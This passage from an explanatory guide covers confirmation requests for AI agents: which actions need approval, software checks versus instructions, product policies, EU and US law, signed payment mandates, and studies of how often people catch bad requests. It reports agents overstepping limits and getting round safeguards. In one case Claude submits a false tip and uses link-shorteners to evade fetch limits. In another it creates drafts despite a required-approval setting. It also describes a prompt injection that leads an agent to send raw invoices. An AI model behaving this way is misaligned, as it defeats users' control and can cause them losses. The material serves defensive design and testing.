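The model may have broken no explicit rule, since whoever wrote the list of prohibitions presumably hadn't thought of a police tip form. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions another case, in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given.

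Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. They come from testing and internal use, so they don't show how often customers' agents behave this way. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations, built tools that blocked all of the described cases when it tried them, and acknowledged that alignment training alone is not yet enough. The first two measures work whether or not the model follows its instructions.

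### An instruction to ask and a check in software

Yue's instruction, "don't action until I tell you to", is only one part of the model's input. It works only if it is still in that input, covers the case at hand and takes priority over finishing the job. If her setup had also paused each deletion in software, a lost instruction would have left a request waiting on her screen, and she would not have had to run to the Mac mini.

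*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a design of this kind. The system works out which operations a user's task implies, down to details such as the account number and amount of a bank transfer. Any call that differs from those operations opens a permission dialog, regardless of why it differs or how confident the agent is.

A developer has to test the two kinds of protection differently. Only repeated trials can estimate how often an agent follows an instruction. If an agent asks before deleting in all 300 of its test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, an agent that makes 20 deletions a week would make about ten a year without approval. The estimate also holds only for conditions like those in the test, and Yue's practice inbox shows how easily real conditions can differ.

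To test a software check, the tester looks for a way around it. The agent in Yue's screenshot was running terminal commands, so a pause attached only to a "delete email" tool would not have stopped it. Anthropic's report describes a similar weakness, in which Claude used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. The tester should therefore try to get the same result without confirmation by every route the agent has, including the shell, the browser and any password or access token it can find. Even one success means the check is flawed, however many other attempts it blocked.

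A software check can pause every permanent deletion for confirmation, but it can't easily distinguish a generated thumbnail from the only copy of a thesis, so it will produce many pointless questions. An instruction to the agent can draw that distinction, but it will sometimes fail. If a missed question would make the user lose something she can't get back, the developer should put the check in software and accept some unnecessary questions. An instruction is enough for moving a thumbnail to the Trash.

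## Choosing which actions require confirmation

A pause in software protects the user only from the actions that trigger it, so the developer has to decide which ones do.

For each action, the assistant can act without reporting it, act and then report it, ask first, or never act and leave the step to the user. The last option suits anything the user has forbidden and a few steps where her approval would be worth little. For example, if a browser warns that a payment page isn't secure, her approval based on the assistant's description of the page doesn't make the page genuine.

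### Sorting ten actions from the Lisbon trip

Five questions, taken in order, settle most other cases:

1. Did she ask for it? If her own words name the action and the detail that makes it risky, the assistant can act and report.
2. Can she undo it? If she can fully restore things once she hears about it, skip to question 4.
3. How large is the loss? Ask if a mistake could cost her more than a set amount.
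4. Does it affect anyone else? Ask if another person could lose by it or treat it as a commitment.
5. Does it expose private data? Ask if someone would receive information they don't already have, unless she has approved that use.

If none of these is a reason to ask the user first, the assistant can act. It should then report what it did, unless it only read or prepared something.

A user's request counts as confirmation only if it is specific enough. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic requires the user to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a code repository, has no effect unless the user names the branch. By that standard, "get me to the Lisbon conference" doesn't cover a non-refundable fare, but "buy the €240 non-refundable ticket for Tuesday at 18:40" does, as long as nothing changes before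 the purchase.

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, is stricter. It recommends confirming every financial transaction at the moment of payment, whatever the user wrote earlier. This extra confirmation lets the user catch a wrong flight that the assistant has mistaken for the right one. A developer whose software can't compare the purchase with the user's own words should follow OpenAI's rule.

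Whether she can undo an action often depends on timing. A hotel booking with free cancellation until Monday is reversible only if the assistant's report reaches her before then. For losses she can't reverse, the pessimistic assumptions used earlier put the limit for acting without confirmation at about $10, or roughly €10. The limit should apply to the total for the trip, because otherwise the assistant could buy ten extras at €6 each without asking her.

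The last two questions apply even to reversible actions. The traveller can return a meeting to its original time, but that doesn't help a colleague who has already rearranged childcare, and nobody can make a passport number private again once other people have read it.

| Action | What settles it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Compare fares and hotels | It only reads public pages | Act |
| Add the flight times to her private calendar | She can delete the entry | Act and report |
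| Reserve a room with free cancellation, on a site that already has her details | She can cancel until Monday | Act and report |
| Pay €6 for an aisle seat | The loss is below the limit | Act and report |
| Email the organisers to ask when registration opens | It commits her to nothing and reveals nothing new | Act and report |
| Email the organisers to accept a place on a panel | They will rely on her answer | Ask |
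| Buy the €240 non-refundable ticket | She can't get the money back | Ask |
| Move Thursday's meeting with three colleagues | The change may inconvenience them | Ask |
| Enter her passport number in the hotel's check-in form | The hotel doesn't have it yet | Ask |
| Click past a security warning on a payment page | Her approval can't make the page safe | Never |

The hotel room is the most debatable entry. People forget to cancel, and a no-show fee can be as much as the price of a night's stay. A developer who expects users to ignore reports should make the assistant ask first.

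The five questions also miss actions that are merely odd. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, recommends human approval for atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. For the traveller, a fare at twice her usual price would be a good reason to ask for confirmation, even if it were refundable.

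### Why sorting by tool name fails

The two emails in the table use the same tool and go to the same people, so a rule for "send email" must either let the assistant commit the traveller to a panel without asking her or interrupt her over registration times. Yet existing systems define permissions mainly through technical units such as tools and their arguments, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*.

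Sorting actions by verb has the same weakness. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. That agent would need approval even for the private calendar entry. A rule that treats reading as harmless can also leak data. OpenAI counts visiting a web address that contains sensitive data as sending that data, because the site receives the address. It also counts typing such data into a form, even before anyone submits it.

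A call's arguments are a better guide than its name to whether it needs confirmation. IMDA describes how CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, handles a command that fetches documentation from a website. The user can approve the command permanently, but CodeBuddy can ask again if a later version also writes an unexpected file.

Whether an action needs confirmation can depend on facts that aren't in the tool call. By default, Anthropic's automated reviewer blocks Claude Code from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but lets it delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session. To apply that rule, the software has to track which files existed before the session and which jobs the agent created during it. The reviewer also blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder when the command gives the folder's path as a variable whose value isn't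 visible to the reviewer. The agent can try again with the full path written out.

For email, ordinary code can check the recipients and attachments, but deciding whether a sentence commits the user to something takes a person or a language model. IMDA recommends fixed logic for higher-risk actions and model-based checks where fixed rules can't capture the risk. A developer could therefore make the assistant ask about every message with an attachment or a new recipient, and leave the rest to a model that leans towards asking. OpenAI's Apple Messages plugin avoids having to decide which messages need confirmation. By default, ChatGPT has the user approve both the message and the recipients before sending, according to an August 2026 release note.

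### Where current products draw the line

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treat purchases as serious, but they disagree about whether the agent or the user should make them. The table compares OpenAI's guide for developers with two guides to agents that work in the user's browser: Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

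| Action | OpenAI's guide | Google's auto browse | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a purchase | Ask immediately before | Ask, or have the user finish it | Never |
| Send a message | Ask immediately before | Ask | Depends on the permission mode |
| Permanently delete data | Ask immediately before | Ask before modifying the user's data | Never |
| Handle sensitive data | Ask, unless the user has approved that specific use | Ask before visiting sites with highly sensitive financial or health data | Ask in every mode; never handle card or ID data |

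Anthropic's ban protects best against a hijacked agent but leaves the traveller with the most work, because she has to pay for the flight and enter her passport number herself. OpenAI has the user take over for only a few actions, such as the final step of a password change. Google also has the user take over to accept terms of service or create an account.

The Decoder reports that auto browse can find products similar to those in a photo, add them to a cart within a set budget and apply discount codes, but that it pauses before completing the purchase.

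Google's pauses aren't all equally reliable, however. Chrome checks the agent's destination against a fixed list of sensitive sites, but before a purchase or a message the agent "will try to pause", 9to5Google reports. Google warns that Gemini might buy something without the user's permission. An assessor should therefore count the site list as a software check and the purchase pause as an instruction that the model usually follows. Better models make the pause more likely but don't guarantee it. For example, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or misaligned actions such as unauthorized transactions, but the risk remains.

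In ChatGPT's current browsing agent, permission to open a site doesn't include permission for everything the agent might do there. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that the agent asks before opening a new site, unless the user changes that setting. Once a site is allowed, the agent should still ask before confirming a booking or making a payment. The hotel reservation in the earlier table would therefore need confirmation in ChatGPT, even with free cancellation.

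OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings for connected apps such as email, ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". One setting allows low-risk actions without confirmation. OpenAI judges risk by whether an action can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. These criteria overlap with three of the five questions but don't include whether the user requested the action.

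### What Michael and Roesner found

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users decide what an agent may do. Twelve kept the user's effort low, eleven defined their rules formally, and twelve left enforcement to ordinary code or to the user rather than to a model's judgment. None did all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission.

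Almost all of the systems were built on the assumption that the agent meant well and could only be mistaken or hijacked. Only one guarded against the agent's provider. Researchers have therefore done little work on permissions for an agent with its own goals.

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tested Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. These products tended to offer either frequent approval prompts or an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control. In chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve anything in advance. In agent mode, which ran in a remote browser, users could not set any permissions. The agent opened Gmail freely in that browser, although ChatGPT needed permission to reach Gmail through its own connection.

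In the most worrying result, an approval setting did not work. Michael and Roesner set Claude to require approval before creating email drafts ("Needs approval"), then asked for a draft. Claude created it without asking, and the browser's log recorded that no approval was required. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt, which is weak evidence of the cause, but the log is good evidence of what happened. An unsent draft does little harm, and under the five questions the assistant could create one without asking. But the user had chosen to require approval, and she could enforce that choice only by blocking the action completely.

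The tests covered only two companies, and some of these findings are already out of date. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page says the product is no longer available and directs users to a successor, and ChatGPT's app settings now allow advance approval. The method is still easy to copy. Michael and Roesner tried each permission under every available setting, giving the agent the same task in a fresh session each time, and then revoked the permission and tried again. Testing after revocation matters because when the user returned to an old Claude Cowork session, it still had access to a folder, and the app offered no way to revoke that access.

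### What consumer and payment law requires

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive (2011/83/EU) comes close to requiring a fresh confirmation for every online order. Under Article 8(2), the trader must ensure that consumers explicitly acknowledge, when placing an order, that they are obliged to pay. Any button used to place the order must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Otherwise, the order doesn't bind the consumer. The rule covers airline tickets, although most of the directive does not. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a case about hotel rooms booked through Booking.com, the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, not the rest of the page.

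The directive places the duty on the trader and doesn't mention software that presses the button for the consumer. An airline could argue that the assistant's click counts as the traveller's, and the traveller could reply that she never saw the button's label. Until a court settles the question, a developer with EU customers is safer showing the traveller the price and the obligation to pay before each order than relying on advance consent.

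The EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015/2366) separately requires banks and other payment providers to verify a customer's identity, generally with two independent factors such as her phone and her fingerprint, when she starts an electronic payment. For online payments, the authentication must apply to a specific amount and payee, and a change to either invalidates it. If a customer approves a €240 fare with her fingerprint and the fare rises to €290, she has to authenticate again to pay the new price.

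The EU's technical standards for payment authentication (Delegated Regulation 2018/389) allow some payments to rely on advance consent instead of a fresh confirmation. Providers may skip authentication for online payments of up to €30 (within cumulative limits), for payments to payees on the customer's trusted list, and for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee. When the payee collects money under an earlier agreement, the customer usually authenticates only once, when setting it up. If that agreement left the amount open and the charge is higher than she could reasonably have expected, she generally has eight weeks to claim a refund.

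In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every state has adopted, doesn't require confirmation. Two programs can form a contract even if no person knows about it. But section 10 gives businesses a reason to offer a confirmation screen. If an individual makes an error while dealing with a company's electronic agent, and the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it, she can undo the transaction. To do so, she must notify the company promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have benefited from it. The company can't remove this right by contract.

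A traveller who selects June instead of July on a site with no review page could use section 10. She has a weaker case if her own assistant selects the wrong month, because the provision covers errors "made by the individual". If the site has a review page and the assistant clicks through it, the airline can also argue that it offered a chance to correct the error.

### What AI rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies to high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment or credit scoring, so it would not normally cover a travel assistant. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

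Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene, but it doesn't generally require them to approve each action. For remote biometric identification, however, at least two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so anyone relying on Article 14 should check which date applies to their system.

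Singapore's framework, whose current version dates from 20 May 2026, is more specific about agents. It is voluntary, as Conventus Law notes, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA recommends fresh human approval for high-stakes actions, atypical behaviour, and irreversible actions such as payments and sent messages. Users may add their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. If the approver is unreachable, the system should refuse the action.

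The framework also lets reviewers do more than approve or reject an action. Editing may work better for a complicated plan, and an organisation can require a written justification for high-risk decisions. Like the AI Act, the framework warns about automation bias. It recommends regular audits of whether human approval is still effective.

### Signed mandates and purchases while the user is away

Laws determine who bears the loss after an unwanted purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical standard for purchases by agents, lets a merchant check the user's consent before the sale. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, had taken over AP2 by May 2026, according to the unofficial site agentpaymentsprotocol.eu.

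AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorized. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay.

When the user is present, AP2 requires a fresh confirmation. The merchant signs the final basket, and the agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code, with no language model. The user sees the basket there and signs both mandates. Each contains a hash, a short string computed from that exact basket. If the agent presents a mandate for a €240 fare after the price has risen to €290, the hashes don't match and the merchant must reject the mandate. A misaligned agent can still recommend the wrong flight, but it can't show the user one basket and buy another.

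AP2 lets the user consent in advance, within limits, to actions taken when she is absent. She signs "open" mandates that contain constraints, which Eco, a payments vendor, says can include allowed merchants and acceptable items. The traveller might authorize one economy ticket to Lisbon for Tuesday, from either of two airlines, for at most €260. The mandates name the agent's cryptographic key so no other program can use them, and AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows.

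Once the agent finds a suitable flight, it signs the final mandates and sends them with the ones the user signed. The airline checks the basket against her constraints on the purchase, and the service that supplies the card details checks the payment. They must refuse if any constraint is not met. In a later dispute, the mandates and receipts can show whether the agent broke her limits or she set them too loosely.

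Constraints protect the user only against the problems they cover. If the traveller's mandate has no refund condition, a non-refundable fare passes every check. The agent also drafts the mandate from its understanding of what she wants, so the document she signs may contain a wrong inference. She has to notice the error before signing, because she won't see the final basket.

To prevent double purchases, AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so merchants and card services should keep their own record of which mandates an agent has already used.

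EU payment rules limit the scheme further because they generally require the payer to authenticate a payment for an exact amount to a specific payee. A ceiling of €260 and a choice of two airlines specify neither. The traveller's bank will therefore still have to ask her to authenticate when the agent finds the €240 fare, unless an exemption applies or the airline collects the money under an earlier agreement.

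## Designing the request and testing whether people catch mistakes

A confirmation requirement prevents harm only when the user refuses the actions she doesn't want. If the traveller approves whatever the assistant proposes, pausing before buying the non-refundable ticket delays the purchase by a few seconds without protecting her. Some critics think this is worse than having no pause, because everyone involved will believe that a person checked.

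### The false-assurance objection

A confirmation request moves responsibility to the user because she approved the action. But she often can't judge the action from what she sees, or doesn't try to. The developer then treats her approval as a reason to give the agent more power. She ends up with more risk and more of the blame than if the agent never asked but could do less.

Much of the evidence for this argument comes from governments. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compared 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents with research on how people work with algorithms. Most of that research suggests that people can't do what the policies require. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants,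 which raised detention rates. Training and explicit instructions to verify a system's advice did not stop people from deferring to it.

Green argues that the promise of oversight still makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable. For example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court had doubts about a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, but let courts use it in sentencing as long as judges exercised their discretion.

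*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had switched off the car's own automatic braking. The local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

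The traveller's position is more like that of the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In 1979 they shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, partly because the control room had no direct gauge of the water level in a crucial tank. Newspapers blamed human error. If a request leaves out the refund terms, the traveller must also decide without the fact that matters most. Elish also mentions a 2015 Tesla proposal that closely resembles a confirmation request, in which the driver would "sign off" on each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal.

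Elish studied press coverage and public opinion, not court judgments. Operators also don't always get the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer was blamed because the technicians had no way of knowing about the software error. A log showing that the user clicked "yes" would probably make people less likely to blame the manufacturer.

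The objection applies to some confirmation requests much more than others. Governments adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than officials do, and then ask the same officials to correct them, which Green considers close to impossible. The traveller has an advantage over those officials because she knows better than any assistant whether she can leave on Tuesday evening, so she can judge a request that clearly states that time. She loses this advantage if the request shows a computer command and she can't tell what it would do. The claim that developers expand an agent's powers because users approve its actions is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from courts and public agencies, not from consumer products.

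Later researchers accept much of this criticism but still see a role for oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls the evidence mixed and looks for the conditions under which oversight works. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree that poor designs give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They say a person can intervene only if she understands that something is wrong and has the means to stop it.

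In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail. People trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved, but Laux points out that this trust is misplaced if the human's check doesn't work. Green would also keep human oversight, but would treat it as ineffective until experiments show otherwise. A developer can likewise assume that a confirmation request is ineffective until experiments show that it helps people catch mistakes.

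### What 1,053 testers approved

The largest experiment on agents' permission prompts is Anthropic's study from August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

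With so many testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points. Testers caught the planted command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may already have been the fastest clickers. Asking less often would probably help, but it wouldn't be enough on its own, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

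The study has several limitations as a guide to other agents. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic published the results in the post announcing that automated review would replace prompts as the default for most subscribers, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. It also didn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. The result is good evidence that people approve technical commands too readily when they see a long series of them, but much weaker evidence about how carefully the traveller would answer a single question about €240 of their own money.

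Willison points out that the automated reviewer would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic's figures imply that it missed 116 commands and that the testers rejected only six of those. Adding this kind of human approval to the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### Why people reject plans more often than prompts

Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Approval rates like these don't by themselves show how carefully people look, since users may have more reason to object to plans. They may also reject a plan to ask for a revision, whereas few people want to revise a command that lists the files in a folder.

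The contrast shows that people who approve almost every command don't approve everything. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and it arrives before the agent has done any work, when changing course takes little effort. A request to approve a single action can also describe the outcome in words the user understands and let her change the action instead of just stopping it.

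### What a better display can do

Some harmful actions look harmless on their own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows what went into the file can tell that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

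Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review requests like this one. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the tool call | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
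| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of every step | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. It didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where reviewers missed 7 of 30 with either display. People would probably catch fewer bad requests in everyday use, because half the requests in the test were bad, which gave reviewers good reason to be suspicious.

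The better displays also led people to reject more good actions. Suppose, as before, that a wrong ticket costs the traveller $400, a good one is worth $100 to her, and 5% of the assistant's choices are wrong. The short description would prevent $9.00 of expected loss per request, but mistaken refusals would cost her $7.92. The display organised around consequences would prevent $15.17, but mistaken refusals would cost her $13.46. Its net advantage over the short description is only about 60 cents per request, before counting the extra 17 seconds it takes to read. If she can reverse a mistaken refusal without loss, the advantage grows to about $6. Developers who improve a request should therefore also make refusals easy to undo, for example by having the assistant hold the fare for an hour where the airline allows it.

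### Confidence without accuracy

A clearer display can make people more confident in their judgments without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses websites. In the last study, twelve employees of a technology firm judged whether the agent's final answers were correct. They checked some answers with the usual record of the agent's steps and others with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

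People took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old one. They judged 77% of all answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old, a difference too small to mean much in a study of twelve people. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old.

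This may be partly because the display put a green tick beside each requirement marked complete in the agent's own record, even if the record was wrong. People also tended to accept wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people identified 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

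*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found the same overconfidence among 36 people who used a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did some checking beyond what the study required in 65 of the 71 tasks, but their checks produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed the problem, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

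Asking users to be more careful is therefore a poor remedy. The traveller could read the flight number and the price three times without learning that the fare is non-refundable. The request has to contain the fact that would change the user's mind. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a related criticism, that the EU's rule on automation bias doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

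### Rewriting the Lisbon request

A request generated directly from the assistant's tool call might look like this:

> Allow purchase_fare?
> fare_id: LIS-1840-B, amount: 240.00, currency: EUR
> Allow / Deny

Nothing here would help the traveller notice a mistake unless she happened to know what the fare code meant. A better request would be:

> **Buy a non-refundable ticket to Lisbon for €240?**
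>
> You asked: "get me to the Lisbon conference."
>
> If you buy it, the airline will charge your card €240 now. You will leave on Tuesday at 18:40. If you cancel, you will lose the €240.
>
> You haven't confirmed that you are free on Tuesday evening, or that you prefer a lower price to a refund. Both are guesses from your past trips.
>
> You could also take the same flight with a refundable fare for €320, or leave on Wednesday at 06:50 for €265 and miss the opening session.
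>
> Buy for €240 / Choose the €320 fare / Choose Wednesday / Don't buy

The new version begins with the consequence instead of the command. It quotes the traveller's instruction word for word, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, so that she compares the purchase with her own words rather than the assistant's version of them. She can see that she never asked for a non-refundable fare.

The assumptions come next because they are the most likely source of error. If she looks after her daughter on Tuesday nights, she can tell from "free on Tuesday evening" that something is wrong, but not from "LIS-1840-B". The request labels the assumptions as guesses and omits green ticks, which would suggest that someone had verified them.

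The alternatives let the traveller correct the assistant without starting again. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study complained that they could only accept or reject what the agent proposed. Alternatives also show what a choice costs, since the traveller may not think about refunds until she sees that a refundable option costs €80 more.

For a more expensive purchase, the developer could have the assistant ask the user which day suits her before showing its choice. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice when they first had to make a preliminary decision. The extra question takes time, so it would be excessive for a €6 seat.

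If she approves, the software must buy exactly the ticket in the request. Hossain and colleagues cite research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. Tying her approval to the exact details of the purchase, as AP2 does, guards against this. If she chooses the €320 fare instead, her click should authorize only that fare.

When an assistant asks to buy a plane ticket, the price, departure time and refund terms in the request should come from the airline's records, not from the assistant's description. Only the assistant can list its own assumptions, and it might leave out an important one. To limit the harm from such an omission, the developer can require every ticket request to include the date, the total price and what happens if the user cancels.

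For a complicated task, other software has to work out the consequence, and it will sometimes be wrong. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software flagged 107 of 120 actions that broke the user's instructions. If reviewers caught 75.8% of the flagged actions and none of the rest, the overall catch rate would be about 68%. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice when the software's summary is wrong, and they warn that a confident but mistaken summary could create the overreliance it is meant to prevent.

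### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A developer can't tell from approvals in ordinary use how often people catch mistakes, and so has to plant requests known to be wrong and count how many people reject them.

To test the Lisbon assistant, the developer could recruit people who book their own travel and give each a trip, a calendar and a budget. Participants would approve or refuse the assistant's requests as they would at home. At some point, the software would replace a correct request with one for a flight on the wrong day. As in Anthropic's study, only the displayed text should change, so that nothing harmful can run if a participant approves it.

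The test also needs correct requests, to measure the false rejection rate, because a person who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate.

Planted errors should be rare. If half the requests are wrong, people will check them more carefully than they would in normal use. One planted error in every 50 requests is more realistic, although the developer then needs 5,000 requests to collect 100 results. The errors should appear at random points in each session so the developer can see whether attention declines.

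The results depend heavily on which errors the developer plants. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed between 8% and 75% of defects, depending on the task. A single average would hide these differences, so the developer should report separate catch rates for wrong dates, wrong fare conditions, wrong recipients and so on. At least one set of errors should imitate a hijacked or misaligned agent that gives a persuasive argument for the wrong flight. Another should contain errors that a person can catch only by using her own knowledge, such as a clash with an event that isn't in her calendar.

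The participants should resemble the real users. Advanced programmers in the same study fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. A request that works for the developer's own staff may therefore fail with customers.

Sample size determines how much the results mean. Suppose people reject 14 of 100 planted errors. The margin of error at 95% confidence is:

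1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 / 100) ≈ 0.07

The true catch rate could therefore be anywhere from about 7% to 21%. Narrowing the margin of error to three percentage points either way takes about 500 trials. Comparing two versions of a request takes about 130 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 14% to 28%.

These calculations assume that each person sees one planted error. Ten people who see ten errors each also produce 100 results, but those results aren't independent, because a careful person will catch more of the errors than a careless one. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the 100 results give only as much information as about 36 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 7 points to about 11.

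Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when they had just seen the agent fail visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence of how quickly vigilance fades. Even so, if the person knows she has just seen a planted error, the developer should exclude the requests that immediately follow it from the results.

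Feedback may have a more lasting effect. Participants in the same study fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice may explain some of the gain. A company whose employees approve an agent's actions could still use planted errors to train them, if it measures the catch rate separately.

Testing should continue after release, because real users have their own money at stake and become familiar with the request over time. The developer should tell them in advance that some requests will be tests, let them opt out, and reveal each test as soon as they answer. Asking users how carefully they check can't replace these tests, because people were confident even when they missed defects.

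### When a weak check is better than none

A check that misses most errors can still be worth having if the agent would take the same actions without it. In the earlier example, a question that cost $1 and caught 13.6% of errors prevented $2.72 of a $20 expected loss. If the assistant will buy non-refundable tickets either way, the traveller is slightly better off with the question.

The comparison changes if the developer would otherwise have barred the assistant from buying non-refundable tickets. As calculated earlier, the traveller is then better off only if having the assistant buy the ticket is worth more than about $19 to her. This figure quantifies the false-assurance objection, which a developer will miss if they compare results with and without the question but hold the agent's powers constant.

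The catch rate also limits how much extra power a check can justify giving an agent. A check with catch rate d lets through a share 1 − d of unwanted actions, so it can offset at most a 1/(1 − d)-fold increase in their number. At a catch rate of 13.6%, that factor is 1.16. If the developer expands the agent's powers because users approve its actions, and unwanted actions become more than 16% more common while each does the same harm, users will lose more than they did with a more limited agent and no check. A catch rate of 50% would offset a doubling, and 75.8% roughly a fourfold increase.

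A weak check may also reveal a problem that affects many people. Suppose an agent proposes the same bad purchase to ten users, and each has an independent 13.6% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.864¹⁰, or about 77%. The developer could then investigate and stop the agent from repeating the mistake. Laux calls this kind of after-the-fact review second-degree oversight. It works only if someone collects and reads the refusals, and it comes too late for users who have already approved.

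A check that fails six times out of seven is not enough when a mistake could cause a loss the user couldn't recover from, as with a payment that would empty her savings. Until the developer has measured a much higher catch rate for that kind of request, the agent should leave the action to her or require a separate safeguard that doesn't depend on her attention.

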